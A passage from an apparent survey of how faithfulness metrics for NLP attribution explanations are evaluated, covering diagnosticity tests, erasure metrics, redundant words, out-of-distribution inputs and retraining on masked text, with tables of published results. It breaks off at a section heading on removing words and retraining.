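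Zhao and Aletras also measured the diagnosticity of the hard metrics at single cut-offs. On SST and AG News, diagnosticity rose and then fell as the number of top tokens grew, probably because a large random selection contains enough of the important words. The faithfulness scores kept rising. The cut-off with the highest faithfulness scores may therefore be one where the metric is worse at telling an attribution method from random attribution scores. On MultiRC, for example, a cut-off of 30% gives higher faithfulness scores than 20% but lower diagnosticity.

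### The average attribution score

Soft erasure needs no cut-off, but its results depend on the scale of the attribution scores. For example, if an attribution gives every token a score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test erases all of it. Both metrics then give the attribution a perfect 1, even though it contains no information about which words matter.

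Something like this may have happened in an example that Zhao and Aletras present as a strength of their metrics. Integrated Gradients gave all the tokens in a sports report similar scores. The hard metrics barely separated it from a random attribution, with a comprehensiveness of 0.186 against 0.194. The soft metrics separated the two widely, with a comprehensiveness of 0.997 against 0.003 and a sufficiency of 0.962 against 0.315. If the scores are nearly equal, soft erasure damages all the tokens to about the same degree, so a high average score could explain such large gaps, but the order of the tokens hardly could.

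*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measures this effect with Llama on IMDB reviews. Random scores kept an average of 80 words in the sufficiency test, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and attention weights kept 17. The random scores also had higher soft sufficiency than six of the seven attribution methods, the exception being the paper's new method, which kept 62 words.

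The paper's remedy is to raise all of an attribution's scores to a power chosen so that their average equals a preset level. Every attribution then keeps the same expected share of the text, and the test runs at levels from 0.05 to 0.95. After this correction, random scores had the lowest soft sufficiency on all five datasets with both Llama and Mistral, another large language model. The correction improved soft comprehensiveness less. On SST, random scores ranked first out of nine attributions with one model and second with the other. These results are dataset averages, not diagnosticity scores, but they give little reason to trust soft comprehensiveness on short texts.

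Zhao and Aletras's results for individual attribution methods are also suspicious. On AG News, soft comprehensiveness had almost the same diagnosticity for all five methods, from 0.640 to 0.658, while hard comprehensiveness ranged from 0.314 to 0.512. Zhao and Aletras take the soft metrics' smaller spread across methods as a sign of robustness. It could also mean that soft comprehensiveness detects something the five methods share rather than how well each one ranks the tokens. The average score can't be the whole explanation, because a higher average should raise both soft metrics, and soft sufficiency's diagnosticity on AG News was well below one half.

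Other researchers have nevertheless used the soft metrics for models that generate text. In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) adapted them to six GPT and OPT models. They found the probability of a single next word too sensitive to small changes, so they measured the change in the probabilities of all possible next words. *Noiser* (2025) adds soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency into one faithfulness score. The average score shifts both metrics in the same direction, so adding them does not cancel its effect.

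### Language models as classifiers

Basu and Chakraborty extend the comparison with random tokens to models of up to 8 billion parameters. As noted earlier, their win rates can change sharply when the test replaces words instead of deleting them. In another example, with GPT-2 on 100 sentences from SST, attention weights beat random sets 59.8% of the time when the test deleted all but the top tokens, and 12.9% of the time when it replaced the other tokens with a marker for unknown words.

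The ranking of methods also depends on the cut-off. On German sentiment data, GPT-2's attention weights had a win rate of 47.2% when the test kept the top 10% of tokens and 66.6% when it kept half. The win rate of gradients fell from 54.5% to 42.0%, so gradients beat attention weights only at the 10% cut-off.

Rewording the prompt had an even larger effect. In an inference task with three possible answers, the win rate of GPT-2's gradients was 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. However, GPT-2 was right only 31% to 34% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If a model can't do the task, an attribution may have little to capture, so this result is probably weaker evidence about models that can.

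### Adding noise step by step

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, designed a finer test than a comparison with random scores. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the output of one explanation method. Each noisier version should be less faithful than the one before, which gives a known order. They calculated the rank correlation between this order and the metric's ranking of the versions, where 1 means the two are identical.

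They ran the test on images, time series and text. Their metric, which first trains the model further on randomly masked inputs, recovered the correct order better than earlier metrics. The standard removal metric sometimes gave completely random explanations better scores than explanations that matched the known answer.

This design can show whether a metric detects small losses of quality, but only if the original explanation was good. If that explanation was no better than random, adding noise would not make it less faithful. The degraded versions also all have the same kind of error, random noise, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients have different systematic errors. A metric that detects random noise well may still favour one of these methods unfairly.

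### Editing what a model knows

Zaman and Srivastava tested metrics for explanations that language models write in words. A random string of words is obviously not an explanation, so almost any metric could reject it. They therefore needed a different comparison, and created two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. They call this approach causal diagnosticity.

For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric applied to the first copy should give this explanation a better score than the one about a lawyer.

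In the main experiments the edit is simply a new fact in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava also wrote the explanations to match the edits, because a model's own explanation might not mention the edited fact. They used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks:

- checking facts, as in the Rihanna example
- completing analogies between cities and countries
- counting the objects in a list that belong to a category
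- answering questions that take several steps of reasoning

Four of the metrics alter the reasoning a model writes before its answer and measure how the answer's probability changes. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, Adding Mistakes inserts errors, and Paraphrasing rewords it. Simulatability checks whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares the input tokens that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation, and works for explanations written before or after the answer.

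The table shows each metric's diagnosticity, with half a point for ties.

| Metric | Qwen: facts | Qwen: analogies | Qwen: counting | Qwen: several steps | Gemma: facts | Gemma: analogies | Gemma: counting | Gemma: several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.893 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.468 | 0.838 | 0.859 | 0.724 | 0.435 |
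| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.614 | 0.542 | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.535 | 0.425 | 0.448 | 0.525 | 0.430 | 0.385 | 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.559 | 0.318 | 0.539 | 0.442 | 0.598 | 0.939 | 0.506 | 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 | 0.345 | 0.551 | 0.438 | 0.540 | 0.898 | 0.466 | 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.507 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.512 |

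Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only metric significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. In an earlier version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures and concluded that all the metrics they tested often failed to beat a random baseline.

These scores do not transfer to token attributions, because the metrics in the table evaluate a written explanation, while comprehensiveness and the other attribution metrics evaluate a list of token scores. Filler Tokens has no equivalent for such a list. CC-SHAP uses token attributions in its calculation, but its results here apply to the written explanation and do not show whether the attributions were faithful.

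One finding resembles the earlier results for decision flips. For Qwen on the fact-checking task, the diagnosticity of Filler Tokens is 0.500 when the metric records only whether the answer changes, and 0.828 when it records how far the answer's probability falls. Simulatability also has only a few possible outcomes, and its diagnosticity stays close to 0.5 throughout.

The test depends on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities each edited model assigned to the two explanations, assuming that the faithful one should be more probable. The faithful one was more probable in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the models had already learned capital cities well. The two researchers therefore consider the analogy results unreliable, including the highest score in the table, 0.939 for CC-SHAP.

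Although indirect, this check is an advantage over random opponents because it at least gives a warning when many pairs are doubtful.

Edited models can also expose a metric that ignores the model, such as the adjective-counting metric imagined earlier. Such a metric would rank the explanations about a researcher and a lawyer the same way for both edited models, so it would be right for only one. Its diagnosticity would be 0.5 if the test used both models equally often.

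Even these pairs do not show whether a metric can choose between two reasonable explanations, because one explanation in each pair gives a reason that the model should not have used. To apply the same idea to token attributions, researchers would need two classifiers that make the same prediction from different words, and would need to know which words each classifier used.

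## Arguments that the metrics rest on false assumptions

Diagnosticity evaluates a metric by its results. Other critics argue that the reasoning behind the metrics depends on assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy.

### Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests of faithfulness and traced them to three assumptions:

- The model assumption: two models agree in their predictions exactly when they reason in the same way.
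- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Researchers mostly use the model and prediction assumptions to reject attribution methods. For example, they show that a method explains two nearly identical sentences differently even though the prediction stays the same, and conclude that the method is unfaithful. Erasure metrics depend on the linearity assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse this assumption and consider the criticism of it justified.

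A linear model, whose output is the sum of fixed weights for the words in the text, satisfies this assumption exactly. Deleting words lowers the output by the sum of their weights, whatever other words are present. A single list of scores therefore describes the effect of every deletion, and that list gets the best possible result on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the correlation metric. In a neural network, the effect of deleting "charming" can depend on whether "not" comes before it or "delightful" comes after it. There may then be no single list that describes every deletion, and different lists can score best on different metrics.

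The model assumption also matters for erasure, which gives an attribution the same score for any two models that output the same probabilities for every text, however different their internal calculations are. This is a serious fault if faithfulness concerns the model's reasoning, but not if it concerns only behaviour, as Shanklin and colleagues define it.

### Redundant words

In an invented example where contributions are not independent, a model gives a twenty-word review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Only the words "charming" and "delightful" affect the probability. It is 0.94 if only one of them is missing and 0.20 if both are.

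Deleting either "charming" or "delightful" alone lowers the probability by 0.01. Deleting both lowers it by 0.75, whereas the drop would be 0.02 if the two words contributed independently.

Metrics that delete one word at a time cannot detect this. No attribution can pass the most-important-token test, because no single deletion flips the prediction. Word omission gives both words a score of 0.01. If deleting "film" lowered the probability by 0.03, word omission would rank "film" above both words, and the correlation metric would give that attribution a perfect score.

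Comprehensiveness does better because it deletes several words together. ERASER's five cut-offs, rounded up, remove the top 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 words of this review. For an attribution that ranks "charming" and "delightful" first, the probability drops by 0.01, 0.01, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, an average of 0.45. An attribution that ranks "charming" first and "delightful" last has an average drop of 0.01. Sufficiency hardly distinguishes the two attributions, because "charming" alone keeps the probability at 0.94.

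Even so, 0.45 is a modest score for an attribution that identifies exactly the right words. If the model had relied on "charming" alone, with the same total drop of 0.75, the best attribution would have scored 0.75. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the same effect with small artificial models with four inputs. One model adds 0.7 to its output if either of the first two inputs is present, and 0.3 if either of the last two is. Another adds the same amounts only if both inputs in a pair are present. Both models output 1 when all four inputs are present. If the inputs are removed one at a time and the drops are averaged, the highest possible comprehensiveness is 0.6 for the "either" model and 0.925 for the "both" model.

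The limits also differ between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score using the lowest and highest scores possible for that model and text. On longer Yelp reviews, the sufficiency rankings before and after rescaling had a correlation of 0.47 for models but 0.97 for attribution methods. Unscaled metrics are thus much less reliable for comparing models than for comparing methods on one model.

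The "both" model also shows a fault in comprehensiveness that rescaling cannot remove. Its first two inputs play identical roles in the larger effect, so a sensible attribution would rank both above the last two. Removing the inputs in that order gives drops of 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.85. An attribution can reach the maximum of 0.925 only by ranking one of the less important inputs second, because after one of the important pair is removed, removing the other changes nothing. Comprehensiveness therefore gives its highest score to a misleading ranking, for a model whose workings are completely known.

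Knowing exactly how a model works may not settle which attribution is correct. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple program for scoring reviews. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7. One possible attribution includes only "nice", because the rule for "nice" produced the result. Another gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because the program would still have returned 0.6 without "nice".

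The second pair of numbers are Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes before "good" and 0.1 if it comes after, so its average is 0.4. Camburu and colleagues accept both attributions as correct. In the example of the two adjectives, each word has a Shapley value of 0.375. These values correctly give the words equal credit, but they don't show that either word would be enough on its own.

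Redundancy also weakens a common argument against explanations. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that all three of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions fail for large language models that explain their own answers. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, which undermines the model assumption, and removing a comma can change a prediction, which undermines the prediction assumption. Against the linearity assumption, they point out that a language model may keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses it has been removed. They suggest that this can count as evidence against an explanation that named those words. But the model may have used the words while they were present and relied on something else once they were removed. By the same argument, one would have to reject an attribution that names "charming" because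 deleting the word doesn't change the prediction.

### Human reasoning as the standard

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes three errors in how researchers evaluate attributions and offers an experiment for each. One is to assume that a model decides as people do. Researchers make this error when they treat human annotations as the correct answer, for example by comparing attributions with the sentiment ratings people gave to individual words in SST.

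They trained BERT on RACE, a collection of multiple-choice questions about English passages. Given the passages, questions and options, it answered 65.7% of the test questions correctly. They then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its answer in 64.0% of cases, compared with about 25% if it had picked from the four options at random. In most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person usually needs the question, so an attribution that looked right to a person could misrepresent this model.

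Removing the question and checking the answer is itself an erasure test, so the result does not prove that the model ignores questions. The model may use the question when it is present and otherwise rely on the passage and options. But the model can often answer without information that a person would need, which is enough to support the argument against using human annotations as ground truth.

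Ju and colleagues still see some value in human annotations. Methods based on gradients or erasure do not use the annotations, so if their scores match human judgement, the match probably comes from the model. A mismatch is much weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because an attribution that looks wrong to people may faithfully describe a model that works in an unexpected way. The criticism of human annotations does not affect comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which do not rely on human judgement.

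### One attribution method as the standard for another

Circularity is the objection that affects erasure metrics most directly. Some of these metrics delete words just as leave-one-out does, and Ju and colleagues treat every erasure metric as an attribution method. On this view, the metric measures how closely two attribution methods agree, not how faithful either is.

They tested this on a BERT classifier trained on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, using three methods that remove words in different ways: leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE. Marg replaces a word with others that BERT considers likely in that position. HEDGE scores a stretch of text by replacing all other words with padding tokens, which normally only fill unused space. The table gives results for three versions of AOPC, where higher is better.

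| Method | Important words deleted | Important words replaced by likely words | Unimportant words replaced by padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each attribution method does best on the version of the erasure metric that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues say that they can make any of the three methods score highest, and that researchers should stop using erasure metrics to compare attribution methods.

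The evidence is weaker for HEDGE than for the other two. HEDGE came last in both tests that removed important words and won only when the test removed unimportant words, which measures something different, closer to sufficiency. The comparison between leave-one-out and Marg is fairer because only the type of removal changed. Their order reversed, although Marg's lead was just 0.013. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that for images, too, the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to what replaces the removed parts.

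Circularity also affects metrics that do not rank words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a metric that checks whether an attribution's scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for a baseline. Integrated Gradients passes by construction, but an attribution that assigned the whole difference to a comma would also pass.

### Unstable attributions

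The third error Ju and colleagues describe is blaming the attribution method when its scores change but the prediction doesn't. Some researchers look for small changes in wording that preserve the meaning and the predicted class but produce a very different attribution. One such attack, ExplainFooler, lowered the rank correlation between the old and new attributions by more than 20% while changing less than 10% of the words on average. Its developers concluded that Integrated Gradients and LIME were fragile.

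This conclusion depends on the prediction assumption. Predicting the same class for both inputs is poor evidence that the model reasoned the same way, especially when there are only two classes, since a model that guessed at random would repeat its prediction half the time. If the new wording changed how the model reached its prediction, a faithful attribution should change too.

To show that this happens, Ju and colleagues needed a model whose reasoning they could observe without an attribution method. They built one from an extractor that selects some of the words and a classifier that sees only those words. On SST-2 the extractor selects 20% of the words, and the model is 85.6% accurate. They then looked for rewordings that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible.

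Changing 10% of the words left an average overlap of 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the old and new selections, even though synonyms counted as the same word. In 31.8% of the sentences, the two selections had no words in common. Changing 20% of the words raised that share to 50.5%.

In those sentences, the classifier made the same prediction from entirely different words. The figures come from a search for bad cases in an unusual type of model, so they do not measure how often ordinary classifiers change which words they rely on. Redundancy may also explain some of these cases, because if two words are equally good evidence, a small change elsewhere could easily make the extractor pick one instead of the other.

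Ju and colleagues suggest testing stability only on models trained to resist such attacks, and leaving out predictions with low confidence. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) accepts their objection but instead uses small changes that do alter the prediction, on the premise that a faithful attribution should change too. Neither approach tests comprehensiveness or sufficiency, and the objection mainly defends attribution methods against unfair criticism.

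### Searching for the best-scoring attribution

If a high comprehensiveness score means that an attribution is faithful, one could search for the attribution with the highest score instead of using LIME or Integrated Gradients. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already searched for sets of words that do well on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Zhou and Julie Shah turned the idea into a general argument about metrics. They say that an attribution "solves" a metric for a given text if no other attribution scores better. Word omission, for example, solves both the correlation metric (in their version, which uses ranks) and the most-important-token test.

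Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to solve. Both depend only on the order of the words, but the average sentence in their SST data has 19 words, which can be ranked in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways. Zhou and Shah therefore used beam search, a method that builds many partial rankings and keeps the most promising ones. It works as follows:

1. Try each word as the most important one and calculate comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for the ranking so far.
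2. Keep the best 100 partial rankings, or all of them if there are fewer.
3. Extend each of these with every remaining word, and again keep the best 100.
4. Repeat until every word has a rank, then choose the ranking with the best total.

The search can compare unfinished rankings because both metrics are sums with one term per step, and each term depends only on the words ranked so far. Zhou and Shah average each metric over every possible number of removed words instead of ERASER's five cut-offs. They compared the search with five attribution methods on a RoBERTa model, including SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

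| Attribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Word omission | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

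The search did best on both metrics. It took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. A version that kept only one partial ranking at each step took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697.

Zhou and Shah checked whether the search exploits quirks of the formulas to find attributions that score well without being faithful. The search also did best on the fraction test, flipping predictions after deleting 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME. On the correlation metric it scored 0.438, below LIME's 0.527. When they added random noise to the rankings, the search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of other methods but stayed the highest. Its scores matched human sentiment ratings of individual words better than those of any other method except LIME.

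These checks are less independent than they look. The fraction test deletes words in the same order as comprehensiveness, and the noise test reuses the same metrics. The comparison with sentiment ratings assumes that the model relies on the words people would choose, an assumption Ju and colleagues reject. Zhou and Shah also planted words that determine the label, which comes closer to an independent test because the search does not use information about which words were planted.

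Zhou and Shah's results raise doubts about monotonicity, another of the six metrics. On their version of it, random rankings scored 0.599, better than every real method. They trace this to words that count against the prediction. A good attribution ranks these words lowest, so the test adds them first. The probability then falls before it rises, and the test penalises the fall. With a random order, the probability tends to rise more steadily. Zhou and Shah's result is hard to reconcile with that of Chan and colleagues, who found that monotonicity gave the real attribution a better score than the random one in about three quarters of the SST pairs. The two studies calculate the correlation differently, and they may also have treated words with negative scores differently.

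Conversely, any attribution method can serve as a metric. If attributions were scored by how close they are to LIME's, LIME would always score perfectly. This would not prove that LIME is faithful, so a high score on a metric is not enough to show that an attribution is faithful. Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by whether they measurably help people with a practical task. This avoids the circularity, but it measures usefulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against confusing with faithfulness.

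Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) continue the search for better scores in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They train a neural network to produce image attributions that score well when the most important pixels are added first, which they argue is justified if faithfulness in this sense is desirable. They also show that the best ranking gives the best set of features at every size, provided that each best set contains the next smaller one. Text can easily break this condition. In a review that calls a film "decent" and "not bad", the best single word to keep might be "decent", while the best pair might be "not" and "bad". No ranking can then give the best set at both sizes, and the one with the highest average score is a compromise.

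Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use the same beam search on models that they trained to accept masked text. They acknowledge that a true importance score can be defined in several ways and choose the definition based on erasure. To deal with redundancy, they recalculate the attribution after each round of masking. In the example with two adjectives, "delightful" has a word-omission score of 0.01, which rises to 0.74 once "charming" is masked. Recalculating finds both words, but it evaluates a series of attributions for increasingly masked texts, while a user normally sees only the attribution for the full text.

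### What erasure does measure

The main reply to these criticisms is that erasure measures the model's real behaviour. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares it to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which people judge an event's influence by imagining that it had not happened. In the example, the model does give a probability of 0.20 without the two adjectives, however it works internally. Anyone who wants to know whether a prediction depends on certain words needs this kind of fact, but it is difficult to summarise many such facts in one list of scores.

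*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this limit into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only for a stated set of changes to the model's input or internal state, and only within a stated margin of error. The scores must predict the effects of those changes, and the model must have been trained on inputs or states changed in this way. Suppose we predict the effect of deleting several words by adding up their scores. In the example, the scores would have to predict a drop of 0.01 for deleting either adjective alone and 0.75 for deleting both. The best compromise gives each adjective about 0.25, which makes all three predictions wrong by about 0.24. If the permitted error is smaller than that, no list of word scores is faithful for this model.

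Circularity is also less damaging if the metric measures what the user wants to know. Word omission is the right method for someone who wants to know what would happen if each word were deleted on its own, so its perfect score on the correlation metric is not a problem in that case. Comprehensiveness also does not always favour the methods that most resemble it. In Zhou and Shah's results, Integrated Gradients scored slightly higher than word omission, 0.525 against 0.509, although it deletes nothing. The rule that Ju and colleagues infer from three methods is therefore not universal.

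Shanklin and colleagues argue that when metrics conflict, the choice between them should depend on the explanation's purpose. Their main example is credit, where American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would.

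Measuring each factor's effect separately would work better here, but it fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, as with "charming" and "delightful". Comprehensiveness is therefore defensible as a test of whether a prediction depends on a particular set of words, but much harder to defend as a general way to rank attribution methods by faithfulness.

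Even the narrower use requires the model to process the shortened text as it would ordinary text. If the probability drops because of the gap and not because of the lost word, the drop still describes the model's behavior, but it reveals little about how the model processed the original review.

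## Experiments on whether word removal misleads the model

In the earlier example, deleting "charming" from "a dull but charming film" sharply lowers the probability of a positive review. The model may have lost its main evidence, but it may also have reacted to "a dull but film", a string that no reviewer would write. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution because it is unlike the inputs the model trained on. Erasure metrics produce these inputs constantly, and ERASER's sufficiency test can keep as little as 1% of a text.

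Comparing each drop in the model's score with the drop from deleting random words helps a little, because both texts then have gaps and the difference between the drops should depend on which words were deleted. But one text may still differ more from the training data than the other. Deleting the most important words from a review tends to leave strings of function words, while random deletion leaves a mixture. Researchers have therefore looked more closely at how models react to text with missing words, and several groups have tried to reduce the mismatch by training models on such text.

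### Input reduction

Early evidence came from deleting the words that seemed not to matter. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a procedure called input reduction:

1. Score each word by gradient times input, a quick approximation to leave-one-out.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the remaining words again, and continue for as long as the prediction stays the same.

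Feng and colleagues added a beam search with a width of five to find the shortest text that kept the prediction. The models, which predate BERT, answered questions about a passage (the SQuAD dataset) or a picture, or judged whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence.

The reduced inputs were very short, averaging 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on the picture questions. Confidence fell slightly on the two text tasks and rose on the picture questions. In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

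Unlike the model, people did worse on the reduced texts. On 200 examples per task, human volunteers' scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1% to 40.6% on the picture questions. On SNLI, their scores fell sharply when the second sentence followed from the first (76.4% to 27.7%) but only slightly when the two were unrelated (55.4% to 52.7%). When shown a reduced text next to an equally short random selection of words, people chose each about half the time.

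This is a problem for sufficiency, which would give an excellent score to an attribution that highlights "did". Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because normal training does not teach a model to be unsure about fragments. Another explanation is that the models hardly used the questions, like Ju and colleagues' BERT model, which kept 64% of its answers without seeing any question. In that case, highlighting "did" would accurately describe how a poor model works, and the human results would only show that the model does not read as people do.

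Another observation is harder to explain this way. For a question about which company won a free advertisement, leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word, then as the least important after a single unimportant word was deleted. Erasure metrics assume that importance scores for a full text are a good guide to how the model treats a slightly shorter one, but this example suggests they may not be.

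Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers when the input was a reduced text. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the average reduced question on SQuAD grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. However, any sufficiency score computed afterwards partly reflects this training, because it taught the models how to respond to fragments.

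### Five ways to remove a word

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal used BERT and RoBERTa to study the problem. They reject the usual form of the complaint because, for a given trained model, the probability clearly fell because the words changed, as nothing else did. They argue that asking what the model would have done if the shortened text had been familiar means asking about a different model.

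Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. They imagine a BERT model that classifies single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, the mask token, which this model never saw while it learned the task.

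As a hypothetical example, suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starts, both give "charming" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The first copy gives the lone mask token 0.50 and the second 0.90. The importance of "charming" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

How unfamiliar the altered text is depends on how the evaluator removes words. Hase and colleagues compared five ways:

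- putting the mask token in place of each removed word
- changing the attention layers so that the model never attends to the removed words
- deleting the words and closing the gap, as in ERASER
- setting the words' embeddings to zero
- filling the gaps with words sampled from a language model and averaging the predictions

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, and measured accuracy. Four of the replacement methods were tested with the same amount of text removed and under the same conditions, so differences in accuracy between them should come from how they replaced the words.

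The mask token and the attention change reduced performance the least. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the next-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, deletion reduced RoBERTa's performance by up to 4.7 points more than the attention change did, and zero embeddings reduced BERT's by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. These gaps are big enough to matter because many published scores rely on deletion or zero embeddings.

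Sampled words did worst, often by more than ten points, which is surprising because they produce the most natural text. But the comparison was uneven. For the other methods, Hase and colleagues removed ten random selections of words from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. Sampling was so slow that they used only one selection. Ten fragments together contain far more of the text than one does, so the vote alone could account for much of the difference. Sampled words can also add new evidence, as when a language model fills the blank in "a ___ film" with "boring".

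### Training on altered text

Hase and colleagues recommend training the classifier from the start on texts with missing words as well as full texts. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The best a model can do with such a copy is estimate the label from the remaining words. The probability it gives to a shortened text can then be read as that estimate, and a drop after masking "charming" as the effect of knowing that word.

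The training lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, and by at most 1.5 points. It raised BERT's accuracy on damaged SNLI texts by up to 22.9 points, and the four replacement methods tested this way became nearly equivalent.

The faithfulness scores changed too. The table compares ordinary BERT models with models trained on altered text, for two attribution methods on five datasets.

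| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.44 → 0.33 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.02 → −0.02 | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.27 → 0.21 | −0.16 → −0.15 | 0.01 → −0.03 |
| FEVER | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
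| MultiRC | 0.40 → 0.29 | 0.16 → 0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 | 0.13 → 0.05 |

With the retrained models, LIME's comprehensiveness gets worse and Integrated Gradients' sufficiency improves on every dataset. LIME still scores better than Integrated Gradients throughout, but other rankings change. On SNLI, Anchors, which looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, has better sufficiency than LIME with the ordinary models (0.12 against 0.20) but worse with the retrained ones (0.31 against 0.27).

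Hase and colleagues take the changes as a sign that unfamiliar inputs distort the metrics. They suggest that in an ordinary model, it is easier to find some set of words whose removal sends the probability to 0 or 1. That is plausible, but the training may also have changed what the model relies on, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A classifier that has to predict labels from a twentieth of a text learns to use weak clues that it could otherwise ignore. It can still use those clues when the strongest words are removed, so comprehensiveness would drop even if unfamiliar inputs had not distorted the metric.

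The training inputs also don't fully match the test inputs. Their lengths match those in the sufficiency test, but the comprehensiveness test mostly removes 5% to 20% of the words, and training never included texts with so few words removed. This is probably a minor problem, since such texts lie between an intact text and one with half its words removed. A larger mismatch is that training removes random words, while testing removes important ones. Hase and colleagues tried using real attributions in the last pass through the training data. This took a lot of computation, and the metric scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models.

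### Removing words and retraining

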